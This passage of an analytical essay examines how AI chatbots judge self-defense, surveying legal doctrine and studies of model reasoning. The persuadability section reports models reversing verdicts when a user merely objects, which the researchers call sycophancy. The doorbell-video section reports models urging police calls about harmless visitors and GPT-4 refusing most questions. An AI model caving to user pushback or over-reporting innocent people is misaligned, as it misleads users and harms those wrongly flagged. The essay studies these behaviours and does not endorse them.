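*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* is a California precedent on warnings. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and about two months later he did. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. This duty applies even if the attack isn't imminent.

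*Tarasoff* is an imperfect guide to chatbots. A therapist has met the patient and has professional standards for assessing him, while OpenAI has typed messages from hundreds of millions of strangers. A later California statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. That limit would exclude some users whom OpenAI's new criteria are meant to cover.

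### The cost of reporting more people

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and other critics object on privacy grounds to having AI companies report more of their users. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A company that wants to catch vaguer threats has to examine more of those conversations, and most of the people it reports will never hurt anyone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold for reporting users to the police might produce 22 reports, two of them about future attackers, while a looser one might produce 1,000 reports, seven of them about future attackers. The looser threshold would identify five more attackers, but it would also report 973 more people who were not going to attack anyone.

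Whether this is worth it depends on how the police respond to a report. If an officer checks a file and makes a phone call, most people would accept 973 mistaken reports to stop five attacks. If armed officers arrive at each door, some of those visits will end badly. Troubled users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help. Geist's objection is therefore strongest where the police have no careful way to handle a weak report.

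The same error rate would be unacceptable for force, because nobody may shoot 1,000 people to stop seven attackers. A mistaken report harms the person it names, but the police can apologize and delete the file.

### Why a limit on force makes a poor trigger for reporting

Self-defense law requires imminence partly so that people who still have time will call the police instead of using force. Requiring imminence before a company calls the police defeats that purpose. A company that took the dictionary definition in *Norman* literally would call only when it was too late for the police to do anything.

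A threshold for reporting should instead depend on how serious and believable the threat is, and on whether the police could help. Timing still matters for how fast the company acts and how much it discloses. For example, American federal law lets communications providers that believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay" give the authorities a customer's messages without a warrant. Such exceptions may help explain why companies use the word "imminent" in their policies.

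OpenAI's principles for ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers already call for a response before danger is imminent. The *Model Release Notes* describe principles from December 2025 under which the model should respond to "credible risks" with prevention and early intervention, and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults.

Adults need early help too. On a narrow reading, the Model Spec's section on imminent harm wouldn't cover a woman in Judy Norman's position who writes that her husband will kill her one day, even though a model can help her most before the danger is imminent.

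## How AI models judge reasonableness and conflict when tested

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published instructions for deciding whether a punch was justified, so a model's judgment of the fight outside the bar depends mostly on what it learned elsewhere in training. Researchers have tested parts of this judgment by asking models how much of something is reasonable, whether a defendant was guilty, which side should win an appeal, and how to react to a provocation. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

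### Twenty-five questions about reasonable amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 language models with 500 people. They took thirteen legal questions from Tobia's experiment and added twelve, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should last and how many hours a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Each model estimated the reasonable amount twenty times per question, because a model can give a different answer on each attempt.

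None of the questions concerned violence. The researchers also told the models to give only a number, without reasoning. A chatbot asked about a fight would normally explain its verdict and might change that verdict while explaining it.

The models' answers were broadly similar to people's. The researchers found no significant difference of any kind on two of the 25 questions, which concerned construction delays and a coworker's inappropriate comments. They found at least one significant difference on each of the other questions, but the differences were often modest. One measure was how often a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen human answer, where 50% means that neither tends to be higher. This figure was at least 80% or at most 20% on only four questions.

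Patel and colleagues consider this impressive because they doubt that the models had seen the answers in training. Their doubt is debatable for some of the questions. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering an apartment, the models almost always answered 24 hours, the figure in California's statute. Their median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days, the length of the removal period in American immigration law. Unlike self-defense law, these areas of law set specific numbers, so the models may have been recalling a rule while the people were guessing what seemed fair.

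### One answer for everybody

The models differed from people most clearly in how little their answers varied. Asked what a city may charge for a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, most models said $50. Half of the human answers were at least $75 away from the human median. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually with the models' answers closer together. The exceptions included immigration detention, where the models varied more than people did. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule.

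If a model judged disputes about force consistently, two men who threw the same punch in the same circumstances would get the same verdict, which is an advantage over juries, who can't guarantee this. But on a jury, eleven other people can challenge a mistaken juror. If a model wrongly judges that a shove never justifies a punch, it will give the same wrong verdict to everyone who asks, and those users won't learn that other reasonable people would have judged them differently.

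Models agree with each other less when a question sets one principle against another, as when Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had them check answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Judging a fight is probably more like that task than like naming a number of hours.

Models' moral judgments also vary with the language of the question. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their judgments with those of people who had answered in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. They also did slightly better in English than in Chinese on a set of dilemmas from China. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, many of them small, and some of the gap may reflect the models' weak Hindi. Still, a model could judge the same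 fight differently depending on the language a witness uses to describe it.

### Whose judgments the models resemble

The models' answers often favored the government or companies when they differed from people's. The table gives the median answers that Patel and colleagues report.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
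| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The researchers did not write the questions to measure such a bias, and they call the finding preliminary. The result may partly reflect that the models have more accurate information than people do about how long trials and detentions take. People who have never waited for a trial may not realize that six weeks would be fast. But a model that judges reasonableness by official practice could also be too lenient toward a police officer who used force, if officers often use that much.

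The models' answers were also slightly closer to some groups' answers than to others'. Patel and colleagues treated each group's 25 answers as a profile and scored its similarity to the models' profile, with a maximum of 1. White respondents scored 0.702 and nonwhite respondents 0.686. Men scored higher than women, people aged 45 or over higher than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree higher than those without one.

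All of these gaps are small. They were statistically significant, but the researchers tested them on thousands of simulated pairings drawn from the same set of answers, and with enough draws almost any gap becomes significant. The groups of people also hardly disagreed with each other, differing significantly on only three of the 25 questions, all three about money. People disagree much more about violence, so the models might side with one group more strongly there. Kahan and Braman's stories modeled on *Norman* and *Goetz* would test this better than questions about loans and landlords.

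### A model as the reasonable person

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants to use the resemblance between models and people. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), he repeated three published experiments using language models in place of human subjects and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts.

The models reproduced some patterns in human judgment that one would not predict from legal textbooks. In negligence cases, their judgments, like those of the human subjects, depended more on what other people usually do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost. They also judged, as people do, that a lie about an important detail, such as a used car's accident history, undermines consent less than a lie about what the transaction is. A model that had only memorized doctrine would probably not have shown either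 pattern.

Arbel suggests that models could become "a dictionary for reasonableness judgments", which judges could consult instead of relying on intuition. Surveys of ordinary people are slow and expensive, so judges rarely have one. In a later summary of the article, Arbel also stresses that models need careful validation, because they may be poorly calibrated and their answers may change with the wording of a question.

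A model that accurately predicts public judgments of reasonableness will also reproduce the public's prejudices. If most people would be quicker to fear a Black stranger, the model would classify that fear as reasonable, and Armour's "reasonable racist" could cite it in his defense. A developer who wants a model to reach fair verdicts therefore can't measure success only by agreement with the public. The uniformity that Patel and colleagues found is a second problem, because a judge who asks a model what people think may get the most common opinion without learning how many people reject it.

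### Acquittals that models miss

Courts have decided many cases of alleged self-defense, so researchers can also compare models with real verdicts. For *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts. The courts had acquitted in 2,121 of these cases, 431 of them because of a justification such as self-defense, the victim's consent or an emergency.

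The models had to predict the verdict from the prosecution's description of the facts. Prosecutors write these descriptions to show that the defendant is guilty, but they often include facts that help the defendant. In one case, a man got out of a car after an argument, kicked its door and then punched the driver in the eye and chest. The driver grappled with the man to restrain him, and both fell. The man hit his head and died days later. The description doesn't mention self-defense, so the model has to infer it from the order of events.

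In the basic version of the test, a model followed the three steps of a criminal judgment in countries such as Germany and South Korea. It decided whether the act met the definition of a crime, then whether it was justified, and finally whether the defendant was personally to blame. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, wrongly convicted 86% of the defendants whom the courts had found justified.

Jeong and Lee then added a defense lawyer, played by the same model with different instructions. After each step, the lawyer looked for reasonable doubt in the description and wrote the best argument it could for the defendant. The model acting as judge read the argument and decided again. Wrongful convictions in the justification cases fell from 86% to 17%.

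With this model, the lawyer also helped guilty defendants, raising their acquittal rate from 10% to 31%. The conviction rate for innocent defendants fell from about 84% to 17%. Both courts are bad, but most people who accept the presumption of innocence would prefer the one with a lawyer.

Another small model, Gemma-2-9B, improved almost as much, but two others gained much less, and one got worse.

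| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, basic version | With the defense lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 58% |

The last two are commercial models, and with GPT-4.1 mini the lawyer made almost no difference to the share of wrongful convictions. Where results did improve, the lawyer was only part of the reason, because the full procedure also differs from the basic version in other ways. On a separate set of cases with artificial acquittals, wrongful convictions fell from 56% to 39% without a lawyer and to 23% with one, so the lawyer accounted for only about half of the gain. The lawyer's one-sided role did matter, since wrongful convictions went back up to 56% when the researchers replaced the lawyer with a neutral critic that only checked the reasoning.

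### Ten minutes on the floor

Jeong and Lee describe a case that shows how the lawyer changes a verdict. In November 2019, a 76-year-old man lost money in a card game at the defendant's home. He fetched a knife, shouted that he would kill the defendant, and gave him shallow cuts on the abdomen and elbow. Somebody took the knife and threw it onto a sofa. The defendant knocked the man down, pressed a knee against his neck and called the police. Six minutes later he called again to ask why they hadn't come. The man kept struggling and threatening to kill him, so the defendant held him there for about ten minutes, until officers arrived. The man died of asphyxiation.

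The model first decided that the force was not justified, because the danger ended once the knife was gone and ten minutes of pressure on an old man's neck was excessive. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the defendant was waiting for the police and had no other safe way to restrain him. The model then changed its verdict to justified.

Jeong and Lee present the change as a correction, and the lawyer did bring out facts missing from the first judgment, especially the two calls. But the first judgment's point about proportionality had some merit, and the lawyer's claim about necessity is weak. Somebody had taken the knife away. Unless it was the defendant, at least one other person was in the room and might have held the man's arms or legs so that the defendant could take his knee off the man's neck. The lawyer did not mention anyone else. The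 first judgment included the claim that the defendant had disposed of the knife himself, but this is not in the description. A model that worked through the tests should have addressed who else was there.

Qwen-2.5-7B's wrongful acquittals show the same weakness. With the lawyer's help, the model acquitted 404 guilty defendants, 171 of whom had faced charges of assault or injury. Jeong and Lee report that these errors typically came from giving too much credit to a self-defense story when both people had been fighting.

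A model that reads indictments gets the prosecutor's account, but a chatbot usually gets the account of the person who used force, who has reason to include the threats and leave out the knee on the neck. If models tend to accept whatever account they receive, they will miss justifications in a prosecutor's version and find too many in a user's. Adding a defense lawyer would then make a chatbot's verdicts worse, because the user is already arguing his own side. In the case of the man outside the bar, an added advocate should argue for the stranger.

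### How easily argument changes a verdict

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to arguments from both sides of a case. They chose 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, covering both sides of every case. Twenty setups served as judges, including three of the four advocate models. Several models appeared twice, once with more time to reason and once with less.

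Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the cases mattered. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The range was about 66% to 79% when the judges were the large commercial models of the time, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That isn't necessarily a fault, since a judge should listen to good arguments, and these cases had no agreed right answer. But it is hard to know what the models were responding to. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case helped them only slightly, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as substance. Two law graduates who compared pairs of the arguments agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 comparisons. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did.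 The model judges found the older GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest.

The models' sensitivity to the order of the two sides is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the sides and changed nothing else, between 11% and 58% of the decisions flipped, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable, and GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, was the least. GPT-5-nano had also seemed the hardest to persuade, but it apparently couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and was close to guessing.

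The researchers also tested whether one-sided arguments changed a model's decisions. The model first decided a case from the facts alone. The researchers then gave it a strong argument for the side it had rejected, either alongside the facts in a fresh conversation or as a user's reply to its decision. The table shows how often the model changed its decision, with ranges for two reasoning settings.

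| Model | Fresh start with a one-sided argument | Reply to the model's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

The second column is close to what happens when a user objects to a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its view when it considered the argument fresh, but changed it more than half the time when a user seemed to be disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which can develop when companies train them to be helpful. A model shouldn't change its verdict because a man answers "you weren't there, I had no choice", which adds no fact about the fight, but it should reconsider if he adds that the stranger was holding a bottle.

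These tests probably understate the risk in a conversation about violence. The model judges read a neutral summary of the facts, and only the arguments were one-sided. A user who describes his own fight chooses which facts to include as well as which arguments to make.

### Violent replies that models rank but do not write

A model with a hidden tendency toward violence might judge fights poorly, even though judging a fight differs from deciding how to react to a provocation. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, looked for such a tendency with a questionnaire that psychologists had developed for people. It describes ten everyday conflicts, such as a man with a full shopping cart cutting in front of you in a slow line.

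The researchers told each model to answer as 108 different personas, one for every combination of six racial and ethnic groups, three ages and six American counties. Each model received 1,080 prompts, and the researchers measured its responses in three ways.

In the multiple-choice version, the options ran from ignoring the man to hitting or tackling him. Every model chose the most passive options in every conflict, whatever the persona. When the models wrote their own replies, the researchers scored how similar the replies were to passive, nonviolent and violent reference answers. The paper's example replies are polite. In the shopping-line case, the persona asks the man to wait his turn or lets the matter go.

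The third method measures how likely a model would be to produce a reply that somebody else has written. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers can combine the probabilities of all the pieces in a reply to calculate how likely the model would have been to produce it. Myers and Gao did this for passive, nonviolent and violent replies to each conflict and recorded which kind was most likely. They used five models, leaving out GPT-4o mini because OpenAI's interface did not give them the probabilities they needed.

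Violent replies ranked first in 13% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in 77% for a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The other three models fell between these figures. Myers and Gao conclude that the models' polite answers hide violent tendencies.

The scores don't support that conclusion well, because they compare three prepared replies only with each other and not with anything else the model might write. Suppose a model would produce the violent reply word for word three times in a billion conversations, the passive one twice and the nonviolent one once. The violent reply would rank first, but the model would nearly always write something else, and all of those other replies could be peaceful.

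Likelihood also depends on wording. A reply can score well because it is short or uses common phrases, and a blunt sentence about punching someone may be easier to predict than a careful one about talking to the store manager. The researchers had averaged results for human-written replies with results for another model's paraphrases. Their appendix reports that some results changed dramatically when they left out the paraphrases, which should not happen if likelihood reflects a stable preference. Mixtral-8x22B had shown no apparent racial pattern, but without the paraphrases its probability for violent replies fell by 44% when the persona changed from white to Native American and rose by 34% when it changed from white to Hispanic.

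Even before that change, all the models gave violent replies a lower probability for fifteen-year-old personas than for older ones, the reverse of what criminologists find. Myers and Gao suspect that the models were being careful in case a real teenager was asking. That is possible, but the two DeepSeek models reversed the pattern once the paraphrases were removed. The results showed no consistent pattern by county.

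The study shows that several models' internal probabilities change with race and age in ways that are hard to predict. A developer shouldn't treat a model's inoffensive multiple-choice answers as proof that a persona has no effect. But people who ask a chatbot about a fight read the text it writes, so tests of its judgments should start there.

### Doorbell videos and calls to the police

In an older study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 videos recorded by Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. Human reviewers had found a theft or break-in in about 39% of the videos. In the others, someone rang and waited, left quickly or talked to a resident.

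The researchers asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. The models hardly ever answered yes to the first question, and Gemini never did, but they answered yes to the second much more often. Even for videos where the reviewers saw no crime, GPT-4 advised calling the police in 12% of its answers, Gemini in 39% and Claude in 43%. GPT-4 refused to answer most of the time, and the researchers left those refusals out.

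Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency", meaning that a model applies different norms in similar situations. Advising a call without being sure of a crime can be consistent, because a call requires weaker evidence than force does. But a model that advises calling the police about more than 40% of harmless visitors requires too little evidence, and Claude was almost as likely to advise a call about a harmless visit as about a crime. In one example, a visitor stood at a door looking through some papers. GPT-4 identified no crime, but when asked about calling the police, it described the same behavior as possible mail theft.

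The researchers found no clear bias against visitors with darker skin, although they had expected skin tone to matter. After accounting for the activity, the time of day and other factors, they did find that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise a call in areas with more white residents. Gemini, however, flagged actual crimes more often in mostly white areas. Nobody had told the models where the videos came from, but they may have responded to something visible in the footage, perhaps the houses or the street.

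These models are now far out of date, so we can infer little about current models from their rates. The result about neighborhoods is still a useful warning, because a developer who removes a stranger's race from a story may leave in the street name, and a model could respond to that.

### The same fight told by both men

None of these studies gives a current chatbot a user's own account of a fight, like the one outside the bar, and checks its verdict against facts the user left out. Jeong and Lee used real cases, including 118 acquittals they found by searching for the term "self-defense", but they gave their models the prosecution's account. Suttle and Lillis varied the arguments but not the facts.

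The studies also don't swap the races of two people in a fight. Myers and Gao changed the race of the persona assigned to the model, not that of the man who cut in line. The doorbell videos showed different people doing different things, so Jain and colleagues had to use statistics to separate the effect of skin tone from everything else.

A researcher could fill both gaps with one experiment. The man outside the bar would tell a chatbot about the shove but leave out that he had followed the stranger to the door. The stranger would tell another copy of the same model about the punch but leave out the shove. Both accounts would be true but incomplete. The model would fail if it assured both men that they had been in the right, whatever had happened in the fight. It would pass if it asked each man about the missing part or made its verdict depend on it. The researcher could then repeat both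 conversations with names that suggest different races.

The experiment would need a control for randomness, because a model may change its verdict even when the story stays the same. Suttle and Lillis checked how consistently each model decided the same case without any arguments. The most stable model gave its usual answer 97% of the time, and the least stable 71%. If a model reverses its verdict in one of every ten identical conversations, a few reversals after the names change would not be evidence of racial bias. The researcher would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model judged that the man who threw the punch was in the right.

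## The case for using the legal tests as a specification, premise by premise

A model could judge every fight consistently and still apply the wrong standard. Whether the legal tests are the right standard depends on an argument with four premises:

- The tests have a public legitimacy that a company's own rules lack.
- Centuries of real cases have refined them.
- AI models can apply them.
- What the law permits is a sound basis for what a model should say about violence.

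Several researchers have defended parts of this argument, mostly as a guide to an AI system's own conduct. Rane wants AI systems to behave at least as well as a reasonable person would in the same situation. Kolt and colleagues argue that law is more legitimate than company rules and that real disputes have made it more detailed. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them.

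None of these papers treats the law as a complete guide. Rane writes that reasonableness should be "only a lower bound" for algorithms in criminal justice, and Kolt and colleagues use the same phrase for legal alignment in general. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many immoral acts are legal, "often rightfully so."

A lower bound works well for an AI agent's own conduct but less well for its verdicts on what other people do. An agent that sells a used car must not lie about the car's accident history, and the developer can also train it to mention the worn brakes. But if the man outside the bar asks whether he was right to punch the stranger, a model that says yes because the punch was lawful has treated the lower bound as the whole answer. Anyone who wants to base verdicts on the tests therefore has to defend the premise about what a model should say, which these researchers do not.

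### Whose law it is

The argument from legitimacy depends on comparing law with the alternative, in which developers choose an AI's values themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse pictures of "1943 German soldiers" and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Critics concluded that Google had built its employees' politics into the model. Statutes at least pass through elected legislatures, and courts can review them.

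Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, lists three further advantages of law over morality. People largely agree on where to find the law, legal prohibitions are usually clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

All of these advantages are greater for fraud or computer hacking than for self-defense. Self-defense statutes leave jurors to decide what counts as "reasonable", their central term, and a court's ruling on what the word means binds only its own jurisdiction. Legitimacy is also local, since Florida's legislators answer to voters in Florida, not to people in Berlin.

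A developer can avoid favoring one place by using only the rules that most jurisdictions share. But then the developer chooses the rules, and no legislature has enacted the overlap between German, Chinese and Canadian law. Still, lawmakers with very different politics have required an unlawful attack before force counts as self-defense and have ruled out revenge, which suggests that people widely accept these limits. Wide acceptance is weaker support than democratic authority, but a company's own views on violence may have neither.

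A model that learned a word in one place can misapply it in another, even if people in both places use the word. Rane describes AI systems that search drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory is unlikely to distinguish these farmers from poachers.

A legislature's authority is also limited in scope. When legislators make an act lawful, they decide that the state will not punish it, which they can do without approving of it. Adultery is legal in England, for example, but a husband who commits it can still wrong his wife.

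### What the cases have refined

Kolt and colleagues contrast the law with model specifications, which may illustrate a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. Courts have applied self-defense law to cases involving a sleeping husband, a subway shooting and a man shot about thirteen hours after he attacked someone. A developer could use such cases to write the difficult examples that Mowshowitz found missing from OpenAI's latest Model Spec.

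But published cases are a skewed sample. When prosecutors think a punch was plainly justified, they usually drop the matter, and no judge writes about it. American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so most appeals court opinions on criminal self-defense concern people whom a jury convicted. A model that learned about force from those opinions would have few examples of clearly lawful force, and it might become biased against people who claim self-defense. Famous cases such as *Norman*, in which a woman killed her sleeping husband, are even less typical.

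Juries add another problem because they don't give reasons. Goetz's jurors may have believed he was facing a robbery, or they may only have doubted the prosecution's case, and the verdict doesn't show which. Appeals judges do give reasons, but they mostly decide whether the jurors considered the right question. Centuries of cases have therefore done much more to refine the legal tests than to show how they apply to particular facts.

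Some of the most basic questions about self-defense remain open. Funk lists several that have troubled commentators in all legal systems for hundreds of years, including whether self-defense is a justification or an excuse and whether a person who is mistaken about the facts may claim it at all.

Rane is more optimistic. Few disputes become lawsuits and even fewer reach trial, which Rane takes as a sign that people mostly agree on what conduct is reasonable. This is plausible for contracts, but the loser of a fight may avoid the police because he is ashamed or afraid of another beating, so his silence is weak evidence that he accepts what happened.

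The questions are still valuable by themselves. A developer starting from nothing might take years to notice how much depends on whether the man who started a fight had clearly stopped before the other man hit him.

### A judge with one witness

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read statutes and reason about them directly, so programmers don't have to translate laws into computer code first, as earlier scholars assumed. Tests of how well models judge legal cases have had mixed results, but models are improving quickly. Even a model that reasoned about self-defense as well as the best judge, however, would have only the user's typed account of the facts.

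Michael Drejka told detectives that Markeis McGlockton was coming at him again. If he had typed the same account to a chatbot, it might well have called the shooting defensible, even if it was excellent at legal reasoning, but the jurors had a video that showed McGlockton stepping back.

Courts have the video because they have procedures for finding and testing evidence. Rane notes that the American legal system is adversarial, on the theory that the truth will emerge if both sides make their best case, and that people must be able to challenge claims about what is reasonable. In a chat, nobody speaks for the other man. A user who dislikes the model's verdict can also open a new conversation and say he saw a knife, without the cross-examination or risk of prison for perjury that a defendant would face for the same testimony.

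The best reply is that lawyers routinely give opinions based on one person's account. A careful lawyer says that the opinion depends on the client's facts, asks about the weak points, and does not declare the other person a criminal. A model can do the same, and can go through more questions than most lawyers would. The premise that models can apply the tests is therefore plausible when they assess a described set of facts, but much less plausible when they give a verdict on two real people after hearing from only one.

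### When a lenient verdict becomes bad advice

A criminal court decides whether the state may punish someone. Users more often want to know whether they did the right thing or what they should do next, and the answers can be quite different from the court's.

Because of the burden of proof, an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant's use of force was justified. Courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 case that Rane discusses, a Nevada judge told jurors to think of proof beyond a reasonable doubt as seven and a half on a scale of ten, and the state's supreme court reversed because it considered the concept "inherently qualitative." But suppose that a 10% chance of genuine self-defense is enough for a reasonable doubt, and that the evidence in each of a hundred cases leaves that chance. Juries should acquit all hundred defendants, although about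 ninety had no justification. If a developer labeled all hundred stories "justified" and trained a model on them, the model would learn to side with those ninety people too.

The law also makes allowances for frightened people, and these can become dangerous when someone hears about them in advance. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, explains why by distinguishing **conduct rules**, which guide the public's behavior, from **decision rules**, which guide the officials who judge it. In an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "Let no man steal" is a conduct rule, while an order to the judge to hang convicted thieves is a decision rule.

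Dan-Cohen imagines that the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers can send each group a different message. Suppose a gangster threatens to break a man's arms unless he drives the getaway car in a robbery. Lawmakers could tell judges not to punish people who give in to such threats, and tell the public never to help with a robbery. The man would be spared punishment without weakening the prohibition. In the real world, the public can learn the judges' rule, and some people will then give in more easily.

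Much of self-defense law consists of rules of conduct, such as the rule against using more force than necessary. But several of its allowances make more sense as instructions to a court. These include the English rules on honest mistakes and on householders, and the German rule on people who exceed the limits of self-defense out of fright.

The householder rule can protect a woman who hits a burglar with a poker in a panic. Suppose another woman in England hears someone in her kitchen at two in the morning. She is upstairs with a poker and asks a chatbot whether she may go down and hit him. A model trained to match court verdicts might tell her that the law allows householders to use even disproportionate force, within limits.

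That summarizes the law fairly, but it is dangerous advice. It encourages her to leave a room with a lock, approach someone who may be stronger than she is, and swing at his head, when he could be her son, home a day early. The model should tell her to lock the door, call the police and shout that they are on their way. If the man breaks into the bedroom and attacks her, she can still use the poker.

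A woman who hit a burglar may ask a week later whether she was right to do it. A court would probably not convict her. If a shout would have stopped the burglar, the blow was unnecessary, but she could hardly have known that, and few people would blame her. A model that gave her only the legal result would leave out most of what she wanted to know.

### Whether "justified" means "right"

Defenders of the premise can object that self-defense isn't like duress. Duress is usually only an excuse, whereas self-defense is a justification, so allowing it is more than mercy. *Defenses*, a chapter in an online casebook, describes self-defense as affirming that an act that would otherwise be a crime is "in fact desirable" in the situation.

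Berman's *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* (2003) gives "justified" a narrower meaning. Berman uses the distinction between conduct rules and decision rules to argue that a justified act is not a crime, while an excused person has committed a crime that the court may not punish. On this account, calling an act justified does not settle whether it was morally right.

The casebook's view fits the central cases. A woman who breaks a rapist's arm to escape has done the right thing, and a model should tell her so without hedging. But the view does not fit the taxi driver who shot a knife-wielding passenger instead of driving away. Even if he committed no crime under a stand-your-ground law, few people would call the killing desirable. Berman's meaning fits both cases, so it is safer for a model to use when explaining the law.

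The difference between justification and excuse also matters when a model helps a user before they use force. According to *Justification versus Excuse*, part of a treatise on criminal law, someone who provides a gun for a killing in justified self-defense should not be guilty of a crime. But a sane person who knowingly helps a man with an insane delusion to kill someone can't use the killer's insanity as a defense. Similarly, a model can help a user do what the law justifies, but the user's panic doesn't excuse the model's advice.

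Knowing the tests in advance can also help someone contrive a self-defense claim. *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?* (Farrell, 2021) begins with a related case, in which a man plans a crime and deliberately drinks until he is no longer responsible for his actions so that he can commit it in that state. A man who wants to injure a rival could provoke him into throwing the first punch, then claim self-defense. The initial aggressor rule exists partly to prevent this, but a court may have no evidence of what the man planned. A chatbot would have that evidence if he asked what he could say to make his rival swing first. It should refuse to help him, although it may explain the rule to a law student.

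### Two ways to rescue the premise

One reply is that a model shouldn't withhold the law from people just because the law is lenient. Dan-Cohen did not recommend secrecy either. He concluded that sending the public and officials different messages is compatible with the rule of law but leaves unavoidable moral dilemmas.

A model can avoid much of this difficulty without hiding anything. A statute has the same wording for a juror as for a woman with a burglar downstairs, but a model can usually tell whether the user is asking before or after the event. It can tell the woman to lock her door and explain the householder rule if she wants to know.

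A developer could also repair the premise by removing the allowances for fear, mistakes and doubt. The model would then apply only what the tests require of someone who sees the situation correctly. This strict version gives sound advice in most situations, since it permits force only against an attack that is about to happen, and only as much as the person needs.

The strict version of the tests is too harsh for judging people afterward because, as Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Brown v. United States* (1921), "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." A model that ignored this would blame victims for missing alternatives that people only thought of later. It should therefore keep the strict version for advice and make allowances for the pressure of the moment when it judges blame.

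### A calm adviser with millions of users

Kolt and colleagues warn that most laws presuppose human abilities and limits, and that lawmakers expected people to break some of them. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would not hurry even in a medical emergency. In self-defense law, the relevant human limits are fear and lack of time.

An AI model is not under attack and can consider a dozen alternatives before it answers. If a court compared its advice with that of a reasonable adviser in the same position, panic would not excuse a mistake. A developer should therefore hold the model's advice to a higher standard than the user's behavior.

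Calm can also distort a model's judgment. A model that reads about a fight at leisure can overestimate how much the user could have noticed. The Supreme Court tried to prevent the same error when it told judges not to assess police officers' use of force with hindsight. The model also loses nothing if it tells a man to wait and he dies. A developer who worries only about rash advice could end up with a model that expects too much patience from people in danger.

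A single model might also give all its users the same answer, while a thousand juries hearing similar cases would reach different verdicts, which would roughly show how divided the public is. Some of the model's users would later serve on juries and bring what they had learned from it about reasonable force. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar loop in lawmaking, where AI systems could help write the laws that govern them. If a model shaped jurors' views of self-defense in this way, its developer could no longer treat jury verdicts as an independent check on it.

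One important benefit of scale is that a developer can test a model on thousands of stories, find a consistent error and correct it in the next version. Nobody can correct a thousand juries this way. But this helps only if the developer looks for such errors and lets outsiders see the results.

### What a developer could use instead

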